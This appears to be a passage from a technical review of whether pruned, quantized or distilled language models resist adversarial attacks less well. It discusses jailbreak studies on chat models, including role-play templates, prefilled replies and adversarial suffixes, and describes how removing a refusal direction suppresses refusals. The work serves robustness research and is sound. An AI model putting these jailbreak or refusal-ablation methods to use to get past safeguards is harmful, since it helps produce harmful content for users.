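Li and colleagues added two corrections for errors in earlier layers. Pruning those layers changes the current layer's inputs from X to X̂, so they recompute H from X̂. Before pruning the current layer, they also replace its weights with

W̄ = (X̂′X̂)⁻¹ X̂′Y,

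where Y is the dense layer's original output. These are the weights that come closest to producing the dense output from the altered inputs.

Suppose a layer has a single weight of 2, so inputs of 3 and 1 give outputs of 6 and 2. Pruning the earlier layers changes the inputs to 2.4 and 1. The old weight would then give 4.8 and 2. The formula gives a new weight of 2.43, which produces 5.82 and 2.43. The total squared error falls from 1.44 to 0.21, but the second output, which was exactly right with the old weight, is wrong with the new one. In the full method, the new weights are a similar compromise over 256 to 1,024 calibration sentences.

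#### Accuracy under attack

Li and colleagues then ran a word-substitution attack against the models on all 872 SST-2 test sentences. The rebuilt copy in the table comes from their method. Iterative pruning, the conventional alternative, deletes weights in several rounds with retraining in between.

| Model | Weights removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
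| Dense, ordinary training | 0% | 92.3% | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| Dense, averaged (the starting model) | 0% | 91.4% | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| Iterative pruning | 50% | 92.6% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Iterative pruning with adversarial training | 50% | 92.4% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| Rebuilt copy | 50% | 88.3% | 43.1% | 51.2% |

Iterative pruning fully preserved clean accuracy but left the classifier with almost no resistance to attack. The rebuilt copy was about four points less accurate on clean sentences, but more than five times as accurate under attack as the iteratively pruned copy with adversarial training. Its accuracy was 50% and 52% under two other attacks. Even with 87.5% of the weights removed, it scored 37.6% under the first attack, higher than the dense starting model.

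### The distances in each layer

Li and colleagues checked whether the rebuilt copy stayed closer to the dense model by measuring the distance between dense and pruned sentence representations after each of BERT's 12 layers. They used both original and adversarial text, with half the weights removed from the pruned models. The conventional copy here is the iteratively pruned one with adversarial training.

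| Layer | Conventional copy, clean | Conventional copy, adversarial | Rebuilt copy, clean | Rebuilt copy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.132 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| 7 | 0.130 | 0.148 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
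| 8 | 0.253 | 0.255 | 0.131 | 0.108 |
| 9 | 0.188 | 0.277 | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| 11 | 0.493 | 0.732 | 0.232 | 0.063 |
| 12 | 0.687 | 0.690 | 0.223 | 0.035 |

For the conventional copy, the adversarial gap is larger than the clean gap in 10 of the 12 layers, but the size of the increase varies widely. The adversarial gap is four times the clean gap at layer 5, but most of the extra distance is gone by layer 6, so the later computation evidently removed it. The adversarial gap is about 50% larger than the clean gap at layer 11 and barely larger at layer 12.

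In the rebuilt copy, the attack barely changes the gap up to layer 7. From layer 8 on, the gap is smaller on adversarial inputs than on clean ones, and at layer 12 it is 84% smaller. The effect may start late because the attack hardly changes the early layers of either model. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) found a similar pattern in adversarially trained image networks, where the representations of clean and adversarial images were similar in the early layers and diverged in the last one.

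Layer 12 matters most for the output, because the classifier predicts the label from it. The conventional copy's gap there is nearly the same on both inputs, but the two models could still have shifted differently. If the distance is Euclidean, the mismatch between their shifts must lie between the difference and the sum of the two gaps. That range is 0.003 to 1.378 for the conventional copy and 0.188 to 0.258 for the rebuilt copy.

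### How reliable is the table?

#### Examples chosen by outcome

Li and colleagues also compared the models' attention patterns, using adversarial sentences they deliberately chose that their method resisted and the others did not. The figure illustrating the distances uses the same kind of example. All three models classify the original sentence correctly, but only the dense model and the rebuilt copy classify the adversarial version correctly. The table may be based on only this pair of sentences.

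Choosing examples this way can make two equally faithful copies look unequally faithful. Suppose the dense model gives an attacked sentence a score of +1, where any positive score means the correct label. Each copy's score differs from the dense score by −2, 0 or +2, equally often and independently of the other copy. The average size of the difference is 1.33 for both copies. If we keep only the sentences that copy A gets right and copy B gets wrong, B's difference is always −2 and A's is 0 or +2, so the average size is 2 for B and 1 for A.

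This could explain much of why the rebuilt copy's gap shrank at layer 12, where agreement on the label should make the representations more similar. It explains the conventional copy less well, because that copy's gap at layer 12 should have grown when its label changed but stayed the same.

#### Possibly swapped sentences

It is also unclear which of the two sentences is the original. The one given as the original in the figure's caption contains "prepped" and "shrewd scriptwriter". The supposed adversarial version has "poised" and "inventive filmmaker" instead, which sounds much more like what a reviewer would write.

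If only the caption is wrong, the table is correct. If the measurements are swapped as well, the result is reversed, and the conventional copy's gap shrinks under attack while the rebuilt copy's gap at layer 12 grows from 0.035 to 0.223. A mistake in the caption alone seems more likely, because otherwise the conventional copy, which is right on 92% of clean sentences, would have misclassified a clean sentence and then correctly classified its altered version.

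#### Missing details

Li and colleagues don't name the distance measure they used, and they give no intervals. If the table rests on one pair of sentences, its 12 rows are not independent results, because each layer's output depends on the layer before it. The figure uses only the state at the first position, so it shows little about how the other tokens changed. The study also has no control with random edits.

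The two copies also differ in training. Both started from the averaged dense model, but the iteratively pruned copy was retrained and the rebuilt copy was not. Retraining can change hidden states substantially even if no weights are removed. It may also have undone some of the robustness that the dense model gained from averaging. The table can't separate these effects from those of pruning.

#### The copy beats its original

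The accuracy results are on firmer ground, but they don't fit the explanation that Li and colleagues give for them. A perfect copy would have the same accuracy under attack as the dense model. The rebuilt copies, with half the weights removed, often did better:

| Accuracy under attack | SST-2 | AG News (news topics) | IMDB (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, dense | 30.4% | 48.5% | 44.4% |
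| BERT-base, rebuilt | 43.1% | 48.5% | 53.2% |
| BERT-large, dense | 36.4% | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| BERT-large, rebuilt | 47.1% | 53.5% | 55.8% |

The 12.7-point improvement for BERT-base on SST-2 is too large to be chance, since sampling error on 872 sentences is about four or five points. It means that for at least one sentence in eight, the attack succeeded against the dense model but not against the copy. Faithful copying can't produce this, so the advantage must come from some difference between the copy and the dense model.

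Li and colleagues suggest that having fewer weights acts as regularization, which stops the model from relying on incidental details. This is plausible, since task training may have taught the dense model to rely on particular words, and pruning may have weakened that reliance. The amount of retained knowledge, however, can't explain why the pruned copy does better, because the dense model has lost no weights to pruning. Only the AG News result for BERT-base, where the two scores are identical, matches what faithful copying predicts.

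### No equivalent measurement for current models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed CKA between a dense and a compressed language model on both clean and attacked inputs. Some studies have measured parts of this comparison. For example, Rai and colleagues compared hidden states on clean text but ran their attacks on separate copies of the same models.

The closest recent measurement comes from Kaya, who compared 4-bit chat models with their 16-bit originals on attacked prompts. Kaya measured how far quantization moved the model's internal state at the start of the reply along the refusal direction. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average shift was −0.80 when the attacker had already written the first words of the reply, and −1.42 on a different set of prompts that tried to persuade the model to comply. The adversarial gap can therefore vary a lot for the same quantized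 model, although the two sets also contained different requests. Without the same measurement on unattacked prompts, we cannot tell whether either shift is larger than the clean gap.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compares a dense and a quantized chat model with and without an attack. An attack designed to separate the two models widened the difference in how often they complied, but this is a difference in their replies, not their hidden states.

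Nobody seems to have tested two other predictions in this way. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that pruning a chat model brings its representations of harmless and adversarial prompts closer together, which makes malicious requests harder to recognize. Li and colleagues' hypothesis implies that pruning a classifier moves its representations of an original sentence and the adversarial version further apart. Both could be true, because a classifier should treat a sentence and its paraphrase alike, while a chat model has to notice that a prompt is malicious. In both cases the attack would shift the compressed model's representations differently from the dense model's, so a study that reported only the size of the gap could not distinguish the two effects.

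*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) used CKA to compare quantized models with the 16-bit original, but did not compare clean and attacked inputs. The 4-bit models kept the same layer-by-layer correspondence with the original as the 8-bit models did, only slightly weaker, so both would be worth testing under attack. At 2 bits the correspondence disappeared, which makes a 2-bit model a poor choice for testing whether attacks widen the gap.

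*Beyond Output Matching* (2026) provides a better opportunity to test this. It compared several 4-bit copies of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Plain quantization gave an average CKA of 0.993 with the 16-bit model. Training the quantized copy to match the original's output probabilities recovered most of the benchmark accuracy, but lowered the average CKA to 0.958 and the last layer's to 0.740. When the training also rewarded a high CKA, the last layer's score was 0.985. The two trained copies have the same architecture and number of bits per weight, but very different last-layer CKA scores. Attacking both would show whether the copy that differs more from the original on ordinary inputs also diverges more under attack.

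## Do compressed models resist attacks less well?

Researchers have attacked far more compressed models than they have examined internally, and the results of those attacks are mixed. Pruned and distilled text classifiers usually handled adversarial inputs worse than the dense model did. Quantized classifiers and code models often seemed to handle them better, while quantized chat models did better in some cases and worse in others. Some of the apparent gains come from how researchers ran the tests.

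### Text classifiers before 2025

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021), Du, Mukherjee and colleagues trained BERT and several smaller versions of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on HANS, a set of 30,000 artificial sentence pairs used to detect models that rely on shortcuts such as word overlap. Random guessing scores about 50%.

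| Model | Weights | Ordinary test | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| Pruned by 20% | 87 million | 84.4% | 55.5% |
| Pruned by 60% | 44 million | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 82.3% | 51.2% |
| MiniLM (distilled) | 66 million | 83.1% | 51.4% |
| First six layers of BERT, no distillation | 66 million | 80.8% | 51.6% |
| Six-layer model trained from scratch | 66 million | 81.6% | 52.2% |

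Removing a fifth of BERT's weights did not lower its score on the ordinary test, but it cut its lead over guessing on HANS by almost half. On two other tasks, fact-checking and matching duplicate questions, the same pruning lowered scores by at most two points.

The distilled models did little better than chance on HANS, but so did two undistilled models of the same size. Du and colleagues still blame compression for part of the loss. Over three tasks, the relative drop from ordinary to misleading text was about 16% larger than BERT's for the distilled models, and 13% and 15.5% larger for the undistilled ones. The difference between the two groups is very small, so most of the loss probably comes from having fewer layers. The same doubt about blaming compression applies to the smaller BERTs that Rai and colleagues attacked.

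HANS is a fixed test, so nobody adapted its sentences to a particular model. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, ran word-substitution attacks that query the model under test. They removed 20% to 40% of BERT's weights, depending on the task, and used several methods to choose which ones. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Model | IMDB (film reviews) | AG News (news topics) | SST-2 (film-review sentences) |
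|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BERT | 12.2% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Dense BERT with adversarial training | 27.2% | 24.3% | 14.4% |
| Smallest weights removed | 7.2% | 11.0% | 4.1% |
| Random weights removed | 7.4% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Weights chosen for robustness | 55.6% | 28.5% | 26.7% |
| Same search without the adversarial part | 5.4% | 8.8% | 3.5% |

Zheng and colleagues chose which weights to keep for robustness by giving each weight a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. They trained the masks to keep the classifier's error low even when its input vectors shift slightly in the most harmful direction, and added a penalty that pushes masks toward zero. They then deleted the weights with the lowest masks, reset the others to their pre-trained values, and trained the remaining network on the task as usual.

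The last two rows differ only in whether the search used these harmful shifts, and without them the pruned model was less robust than dense BERT on all three tasks. So pruning can lower or raise robustness, depending on how the researcher chooses the weights. Li and colleagues' rebuilt copy fits this, since it was also more robust than its dense original under attack. The figures in the fifth row slightly overstate robustness, because Zheng and colleagues tried several pruning levels and reported the most robust one.

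#### The quantized classifiers

*The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues, 2024) reported large gains in robustness from quantizing BERT to 8 bits. On SST-2, clean accuracy barely changed (94.1% to 93.5%), but accuracy under three word-substitution attacks rose from 6.0% to 27.0%, 7.0% to 16.0%, and 12.0% to 55.7%. DistilBERT improved by similar amounts. The paper concluded that quantization protects a classifier better than adversarial training does.

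However, they generated the adversarial sentences first and then gave them to both models. Their examples are sentences that fool the original but not the quantized copy, so the attack was evidently aimed at the original. This gives the copy an advantage even if it is no more robust. Suppose the attack stops as soon as the original's score for the correct label falls below zero, and leaves four sentences at −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. Rounding then changes the scores by +0.25, −0.25, +0.25 and −0.25. The copy's scores are 0.15, −0.45, −0.05 and −0.65, so it classifies one sentence correctly and the original none. The rounding errors average zero, but they can only improve accuracy on these sentences because the original already gets them all wrong.

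The results therefore show that many of these attacks fail to transfer to an 8-bit copy. The researchers would have to attack the copy directly to find out whether it is more robust.

### Code models

*Smaller = Weaker?* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models of 350 million to 33 billion weights with their quantized versions on programming tasks. The researchers edited each task by capitalizing up to five random letters, replacing some words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. These edits don't depend on the model being tested, so they favor neither version. In one case, the translation changed "a given number of lists" to "a specified number of lists". The original DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B then wrote a program that solved the wrong problem, while the quantized version's program was still correct.

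The share of tasks solved fell less for the quantized copy in 65 of 126 comparisons (51.6%) and less for the original in 54 (42.9%), with 7 ties. If quantization had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The comparisons also overlap, because two of the four benchmarks use the same problems as the other two, with stricter tests.

An extreme result in a single comparison can come from very few tasks. One 2-billion-weight model's performance dropped six times as much under attack before quantization as after, but on a benchmark of 164 problems, that could be the difference between losing six problems and losing one. Comparing absolute drops also favors the weaker model. If the original solves 40 tasks and loses 10 under attack, while the quantized copy solves 32 and loses 8, both lose a quarter, yet the copy appears more robust. This bias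 is probably small here, since quantization reduced clean performance by only 0.4% on average at 8 bits and 1.2% at 4 bits.

Fang and colleagues also report that models with 1 to 3 billion weights tended to gain from quantization and models above 7 billion did not. Meta's LLaMA models fit this pattern on one pair of benchmarks, where the quantized 1-billion model did better than its original in all six comparisons and the quantized 8-billion model did consistently worse. But DeepSeek's 6.7-billion model gained more reliably than its 1.3-billion one, so size alone doesn't determine which models gain.

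In a separate test, Fang and colleagues added random noise to the models' weights, and the quantized copies usually kept working at noise levels that made the originals fail. This isn't evidence about adversarial inputs. The copies may also have received less noise, because the researchers added it only to trainable parameters, which normally don't include quantized weights.

### Pruned and quantized chat models

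The best-known gain in resistance for a chat model comes from mild pruning. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used the Wanda pruning method to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention weights from three 7-billion-weight models. They combined 225 harmful tasks with ten hand-written jailbreak prompts, which use devices such as role play to get around a model's safeguards. LLaMA-2 Chat's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% after pruning. Resistance peaked at 20% pruning and began to decline at 30%. Vicuna also improved, but Mistral, the least resistant of the three before pruning, hardly changed.

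The gain in resistance doesn't come from damaged replies, because Hasan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model attempted the task at all, even if its answer was wrong or irrelevant. The pruned model also kept most of its ability, scoring 47.5% on the MMLU exam at 20% pruning, compared with 48.3% for the dense model. The result may still depend on the prompts, which all use one of the same ten templates.

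Hasan and colleagues' test with an automated attack is much weaker evidence. They tried ten requests on each model, and the attack succeeded on 4 for the dense model and on 5, 4, 0 and 4 for the models pruned by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. They treat the zero at 30% as significant. But if pruning had no effect, a difference from the dense model at least that large would have a probability of about 0.09 in a two-sided exact test, before correcting for testing four pruning levels. The return to 4 at 40% also suggests that the zero was due to chance.

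In *Jagged Robustness* (November 2026), Agnihotri and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction for Qwen3-4B, a chat model from Alibaba. They gave it 300 harmful requests and 300 prompts that invite deception, and used another language model to judge the replies.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with deceptive ones |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 14.7% | 42.7% |
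| 8 bits | 13.3% | 47.0% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% |
| 4 bits, plain rounding | 19.0% | 53.7% |

With 300 prompts, the rise from 14.7% to 19.0% could be chance, but the 11-point rise in deception probably isn't. Agnihotri and colleagues report no confidence intervals and ran each test once. The AWQ copy complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than the dense model, so the number of bits doesn't determine whether compliance rises or falls. The attack that widened the gap between the 4-bit copy and the dense model mostly made the copy's replies superficially compliant.

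Measured compliance rose more sharply in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, from 56.7% in the dense model to 77.6% at 4 bits, but the judge may have mistaken repetitive nonsense for compliance. The share of incoherent answers rose from 3% to 42%, a larger increase than the 21-point rise in compliance.

Distilled chat models are usually small, and small chat models are often easy to attack. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 models with up to 5 billion weights in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, and in 61% of them the average attack success rate was above 40%. Vulnerability depended more on training than on size. In most cases, models trained only on example replies were 10% to 40% more robust than counterparts further trained on preferences between replies. A distilled model's weakness may therefore come from its training data rather than from having fewer weights.

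### Is 4-bit rounding worse than random noise?

In November 2026, Kaya compared 4-bit rounding with other weight changes of the same size in chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, using the noise controls described earlier.

In the first of two attacks, the researcher writes the opening eight tokens of a compliant reply and the model continues. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 18.0% of 562 requests at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, a rise of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). In the second, the model writes the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, a drop of 10.3 points (6.2 to 14.0). Neither model's rate changed significantly under the other attack, and Qwen3-4B's didn't change significantly under either.

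Kaya then replaced the real rounding error with other weight changes:

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six random errors of equal size | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

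(The figures are changes in compliance, in percentage points.)

4-bit rounding led to more harmful replies than random noise did in Qwen, and fewer in Llama. The noise had almost no effect on average, while the effect of the real rounding error grew with the error's size and seemed to reverse when its sign was flipped. The particular pattern of errors therefore matters. In Llama, however, shuffling the real errors within small groups of weights still lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, and three shuffles are too few to tell whether that is chance.

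The 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak than the original did (15.2% compared with 9.5%), so its lower compliance doesn't necessarily mean that quantization made it better at recognizing harm. Its refusal rate on harmless requests in plain language didn't change. The pruned LLaMA-2 of Hasan and colleagues should also be tested on harmless jailbreak-style requests, because a model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak will look safer in a test with only harmful requests.

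The quantization method also affects the outcome. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen's increase but not Llama's decrease, and Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format from the llama.cpp software, did not significantly shift either model. Standard quality checks don't reveal which copies will change. Applying half of the actual quantization error to Llama hardly altered how well it predicted text but lowered its compliance by 5.8 points.

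Small tests can exaggerate these effects. On a preliminary set of 200 prompts, Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 10 points at 4 bits, but on the 400 new prompts it rose by only 3.8. Kaya used the preliminary results to decide which effects to test, and effects chosen for their size tend to shrink when measured again.

### How a test can produce a false gain

#### Hidden gradients

Rounding can hide the gradient that many attacks follow. For example, if a network rounds both 2.3 and 2.31 to 2, the gradient is zero. A larger change, to 2.6, would still raise the result to 3.

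*Defensive Quantization* (2019) shows how to recognize misleading gradients in image networks. Under direct attack, a 2-bit network classified 71.0% of images correctly, compared with 50.5% for the full-precision network. On adversarial images made for a third network, the 2-bit network classified 61.6% correctly and the full-precision network 65.6%. The 2-bit network therefore did worse on images made for another network than under direct attack. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so this result suggests that the 2-bit network's gradient was misleading. A 2-bit network with a different activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) showed no such sign and was slightly less robust than the full-precision network.

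Two other early studies support this. In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, attacks built directly on quantized networks caused errors on 54% to 63% of images, while attacks built on the full and some pruned networks caused errors on 67% or more when transferred to the quantized ones. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019), an attack that needs no gradient required much smaller input changes than a gradient-based attack to fool fully quantized networks, but slightly larger changes to fool full-precision networks.

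The problem is easier to avoid in most quantized chat models because they round only the weights. An evaluator can store the rounded weights at 16 bits and compute ordinary gradients on that version. Kaya made 16-bit versions of two 4-bit models this way, and they chose the same first token as the real 4-bit models on 100% and 99.5% of prompts.

#### Attacks made for another model

In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) measured how much attack success depends on whether the attack targets the dense model or its quantized copy. They attacked the dense version of Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, reused the successful prompts on a copy quantized with AWQ, and then attacked the copy directly. The table shows attack success rates on 56 requests, as judged by people.

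| How the attack changes the request | Dense model | Copy, attack made for the dense model | Copy, attack made for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another chat model rewrites it | 94.6% | 66.1% | 85.7% |
| A search evolves a jailbreak template | 100% | 71.4% | 92.9% |
| Gradients select text to add | 92.9% | 42.9% | 66.1% |

The copy looks far more robust when tested with reused prompts. Attacking it directly removes two-thirds to three-quarters of the apparent gain for the first two attacks, leaving a gain of four or five requests out of 56. It removes nearly half of the gain for the third attack. Only the third attack depends on gradients, so hidden gradients could explain why more of its gain remains, but nobody has tested this.

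*Securing LLMs in the Wild* argues that attacks made on a full-precision model often work better against quantized models than against dense ones. On Vicuna, however, they worked much worse against the quantized model than against the dense one. The argument may hold for networks that also round the values between layers, where a direct attack has little gradient to follow.

#### Keywords and incoherent replies

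The scoring method can reverse a result. When another chat model rewrote the requests, human judges found the attack less successful against Belkhiter and colleagues' AWQ copy (85.7%) than against the dense model (94.6%). Searching the replies for refusal phrases gave the opposite result (98.2% for the AWQ copy and 92.9% for the dense model). A reply can avoid the usual refusal phrases without providing anything harmful, and a compressed model may word its refusals differently.

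Incoherent replies can make a compressed model seem more or less resistant to attack, depending on how compliance is measured. Suppose a dense model complies with 40 of 100 harmful requests and refuses 60. Compression turns 30% of each group of replies into nonsense, which leaves 28 compliant replies and 42 refusals. Measured compliance falls to 28% if a judge looks for harmful content, but rises to 58% if a keyword search counts every reply without a refusal phrase as compliant. Among the coherent replies, compliance is still 40%.

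Careful judges can also disagree about whether a reply is harmful. In Kaya's test with the reply's opening already written, an automatic judge found harmful content in 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, while a human annotator found it in 38%. Many replies reached the length limit just as the model was starting to comply, and the annotator usually counted these as harmful. The estimated effect of quantization was also larger with the annotator's labels, at 19.4 points instead of 6.2, but its interval was wide, from 6.0 to 33.4.

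### Which patterns survive these checks

The evidence for losses is strongest for conventionally pruned BERT classifiers. Zheng and colleagues attacked each model directly, used labels that don't depend on a judge's opinion, and averaged five training runs. The losses are modest in absolute terms only because the dense classifiers were already so easy to fool. Zheng and colleagues tested their more robust pruned models the same way, so the losses aren't an unavoidable result of having fewer weights.

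The robustness gains reported for quantized classifiers don't show that quantization helps them resist attacks, because the attacks were designed against the original, uncompressed model. For code models, the data are consistent with compression having no overall effect on robustness.

The increase in refusals after mild pruning of LLaMA-2 is harder to dismiss, because fixed prompts can't favor the pruned model the way reused attacks do, and the scoring rule counted incoherent attempts against it. But the effect did not appear in Mistral, and better recognition of harm is only one possible cause.

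Quantizing chat models to 8 bits left their compliance with harmful requests roughly unchanged in both 2026 studies. Quantizing to 4 bits produced real changes, but their direction depended on the model, the attack and the quantization method. The most consistent sign of weaker resistance is for Qwen3-4B on SORRY-Bench, the set of harmful requests that Agnihotri and colleagues used. Their 4-bit copy, made by plain rounding, had a compliance rate 4.3 points higher than the dense model's. Kaya used a later version of the model and different software, and found an increase of 3.8 points (1.8 to 6.0). On the same set, Kaya found that 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate was 5.0 points lower than its dense model's.

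## Does compression change the internal signal behind refusal?

In the models studied so far, pruning changed the refusal direction considerably, while 8-bit quantization barely changed it. Four-bit quantization rotated it by about 15 degrees in the one model where a researcher compared the change with sampling noise. Some 4-bit copies refused far fewer harmful requests even though they kept nearly the same direction. Only a small part of this evidence comes from requests that used an adversarial attack, and the rest comes from plain harmful requests.

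### Finding the refusal direction

The refusal direction depends on where a researcher reads the hidden states. At one layer and one token position near the end of the prompt, it is

r = (average state on harmful requests) − (average state on harmless requests).

If the average state is (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, then r = (3, 0). Two interventions test whether the model uses this direction. Adding r to a harmless request's state moves it from (1, 1) to (4, 1), which should make the model refuse. Removing the part of each state that lies along r turns (4, 1) into (0, 1), which should make the model comply with harmful requests.

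Each layer and token position gives its own candidate for r. Chhabra and Khalili computed the candidates from 128 requests of each kind, then used 32 more of each kind to pick the candidate that worked best in both tests. They did this for the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, copies with half the weights pruned, and copies quantized with an 8-bit method or AWQ. Every copy still had a single direction that suppressed refusal when removed and caused it when added. In the pruned copies, however, this direction often differed from the dense model's.

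### Pruned and quantized Llama models

The table shows how closely each copy's direction matched the dense model's, and how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded with and without an adversarial suffix (text an attacker adds to the end of a request). Chhabra and Khalili calibrated Wanda on two kinds of text: harmful requests that Llama-2 had refused, and ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

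| Model | Cosine with dense direction | Same layer and token position | Success, plain request | Success, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, dense | – | – | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, refused requests | 0.351 | No | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.539 | Layer only | 17% | 24% |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | No | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3, dense | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, refused requests | 0.732 | No | 1% | 4% |
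| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.902 | Yes | 4% | 13% |
| Quantized copies of both | 0.990–0.996 | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

(The plain requests lacked Llama's usual chat formatting, so the last two columns are not directly comparable with each other.)

In the one row directly relevant to adversarial inputs, Llama-2 pruned with ordinary calibration text complied with plain harmful requests about as often as the dense model, so testing only those requests would have shown little difference. But the adversarial suffixes worked on the pruned model more than twice as often as on the dense one.

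The low cosines probably overstate how much pruning changed the direction. Chhabra and Khalili compared the direction selected in each pruned copy with the one selected in the dense model, and the two usually came from different layers or token positions. The directions at layers 12 and 14 may differ even within the dense model. The only pruned copy whose layer and position both matched the dense model's had a cosine of 0.902, an angle of about 26 degrees.

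Chhabra and Khalili conclude that changes in the refusal direction correlate with a loss of safety, and that this explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones. Five pruned copies of two models are little evidence for a correlation. Attack rates are also missing for the quantized copies, whose direction hardly changed. Within each model, the Wanda copy with the higher cosine was easier to attack. The calibration text better explains that difference, because Wanda keeps weights that matter on its calibration text, and the copies calibrated on refused harmful requests resisted the suffixes better.

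#### Strengthening the dense direction

Chhabra and Khalili also tried to repair the pruned copies. In one layer, they changed the matrices that write into the residual stream to

W_new = W + α r r′ W,

where r is the dense model's refusal direction and α is 0.02 for the attention matrix and 0.01 for the MLP matrix. The added term multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along r by 1 + α‖r‖² and leaves the rest alone. If r has length 5 and α is 0.02, the factor is 1.5. Outputs that point away from refusal grow by the same factor.

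The paper reports relative changes in attack success, so the new rates given here are estimates calculated from the rates above. The suffixes' success rate fell from 24% to about 14% in Llama-2 pruned with ordinary calibration text, which recovers about two-thirds of the loss. It fell from 35% to about 30% after magnitude pruning and from 13% to about 11% in two other copies, and stayed at 4% in the last. Accuracy on five general tests changed by at most two points.

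The repair takes little compute and seems to help, but it doesn't show that the changed direction caused the weaker resistance. Amplifying a refusal signal might make any model refuse more often, even an unpruned one. Testing the repair on the dense model, and with a random direction of the same length, would help separate these explanations. The general tests also don't measure whether the repaired copies refuse more harmless requests.

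### How similar are two estimates of the same direction?

Varshney (2026) argues in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* that a cosine similarity is hard to interpret without its noise floor, the similarity that two estimates reach when they differ only by sampling error. A cosine of 0.996 between the dense and quantized directions therefore may not mean that quantization preserved the direction almost perfectly.

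To derive the floor, suppose a model's hidden states have d coordinates, each of which varies around its class average with standard deviation σ. Let δ be the distance between the true averages of the harmful and harmless classes, and let ρ = δ/σ. We split n harmful and n harmless requests into two halves and estimate the direction from each half.

1. An average over n/2 requests has a variance of 2σ²/n in each coordinate.
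2. The direction is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n per coordinate, or 4dσ²/n in total.
3. The two halves' errors are independent, so the inner product of the two estimates is δ² on average.
4. Each estimate's squared length is δ² + 4dσ²/n on average, because the error adds length.

Dividing the inner product by the squared length gives

expected cosine ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

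More requests or a wider separation between the classes raise the floor, and more coordinates lower it.

The formula follows from an old argument about the reliability of psychological tests, but using it requires a value for ρ. Varshney measured ρ in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model with d = 1,536, using 256 requests per class. It ranged from 33 to 61 over six layers. At the layer with the largest value, 61.33,

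κ = 256 × 61.33² / 1,536 ≈ 627, and the floor is 1 / (1 + 4/627) ≈ 0.994.

When Varshney split the requests in half, the agreement between the two estimates matched the formula's prediction to within 0.0008 at every layer. The floor of 0.994 applies to halves of 128 requests per class. Estimates from two separate sets of 256 per class would agree slightly better, at about 0.997.

#### What a cosine of 0.996 can show

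Nobody has measured ρ in this way for Llama-2-7B, where d = 4,096. Varshney therefore estimated it from the Qwen value, assuming either that ρ is the same in both models or that the separation per coordinate, ρ/√d, is the same.

| Requests per class | Floor if ρ is the same | Floor if ρ/√d is the same |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.984 |
| 128 | 0.967 | 0.987 |
| 512 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| 1,024 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

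A cosine of 0.996 between the dense and quantized models' directions can support opposite conclusions depending on the number of requests. With 100 requests, the two directions are more similar than directions computed from two halves of the data within one model. With 1,024 requests and the second assumption, they are less similar than the directions from the two halves, which would suggest a small real rotation.

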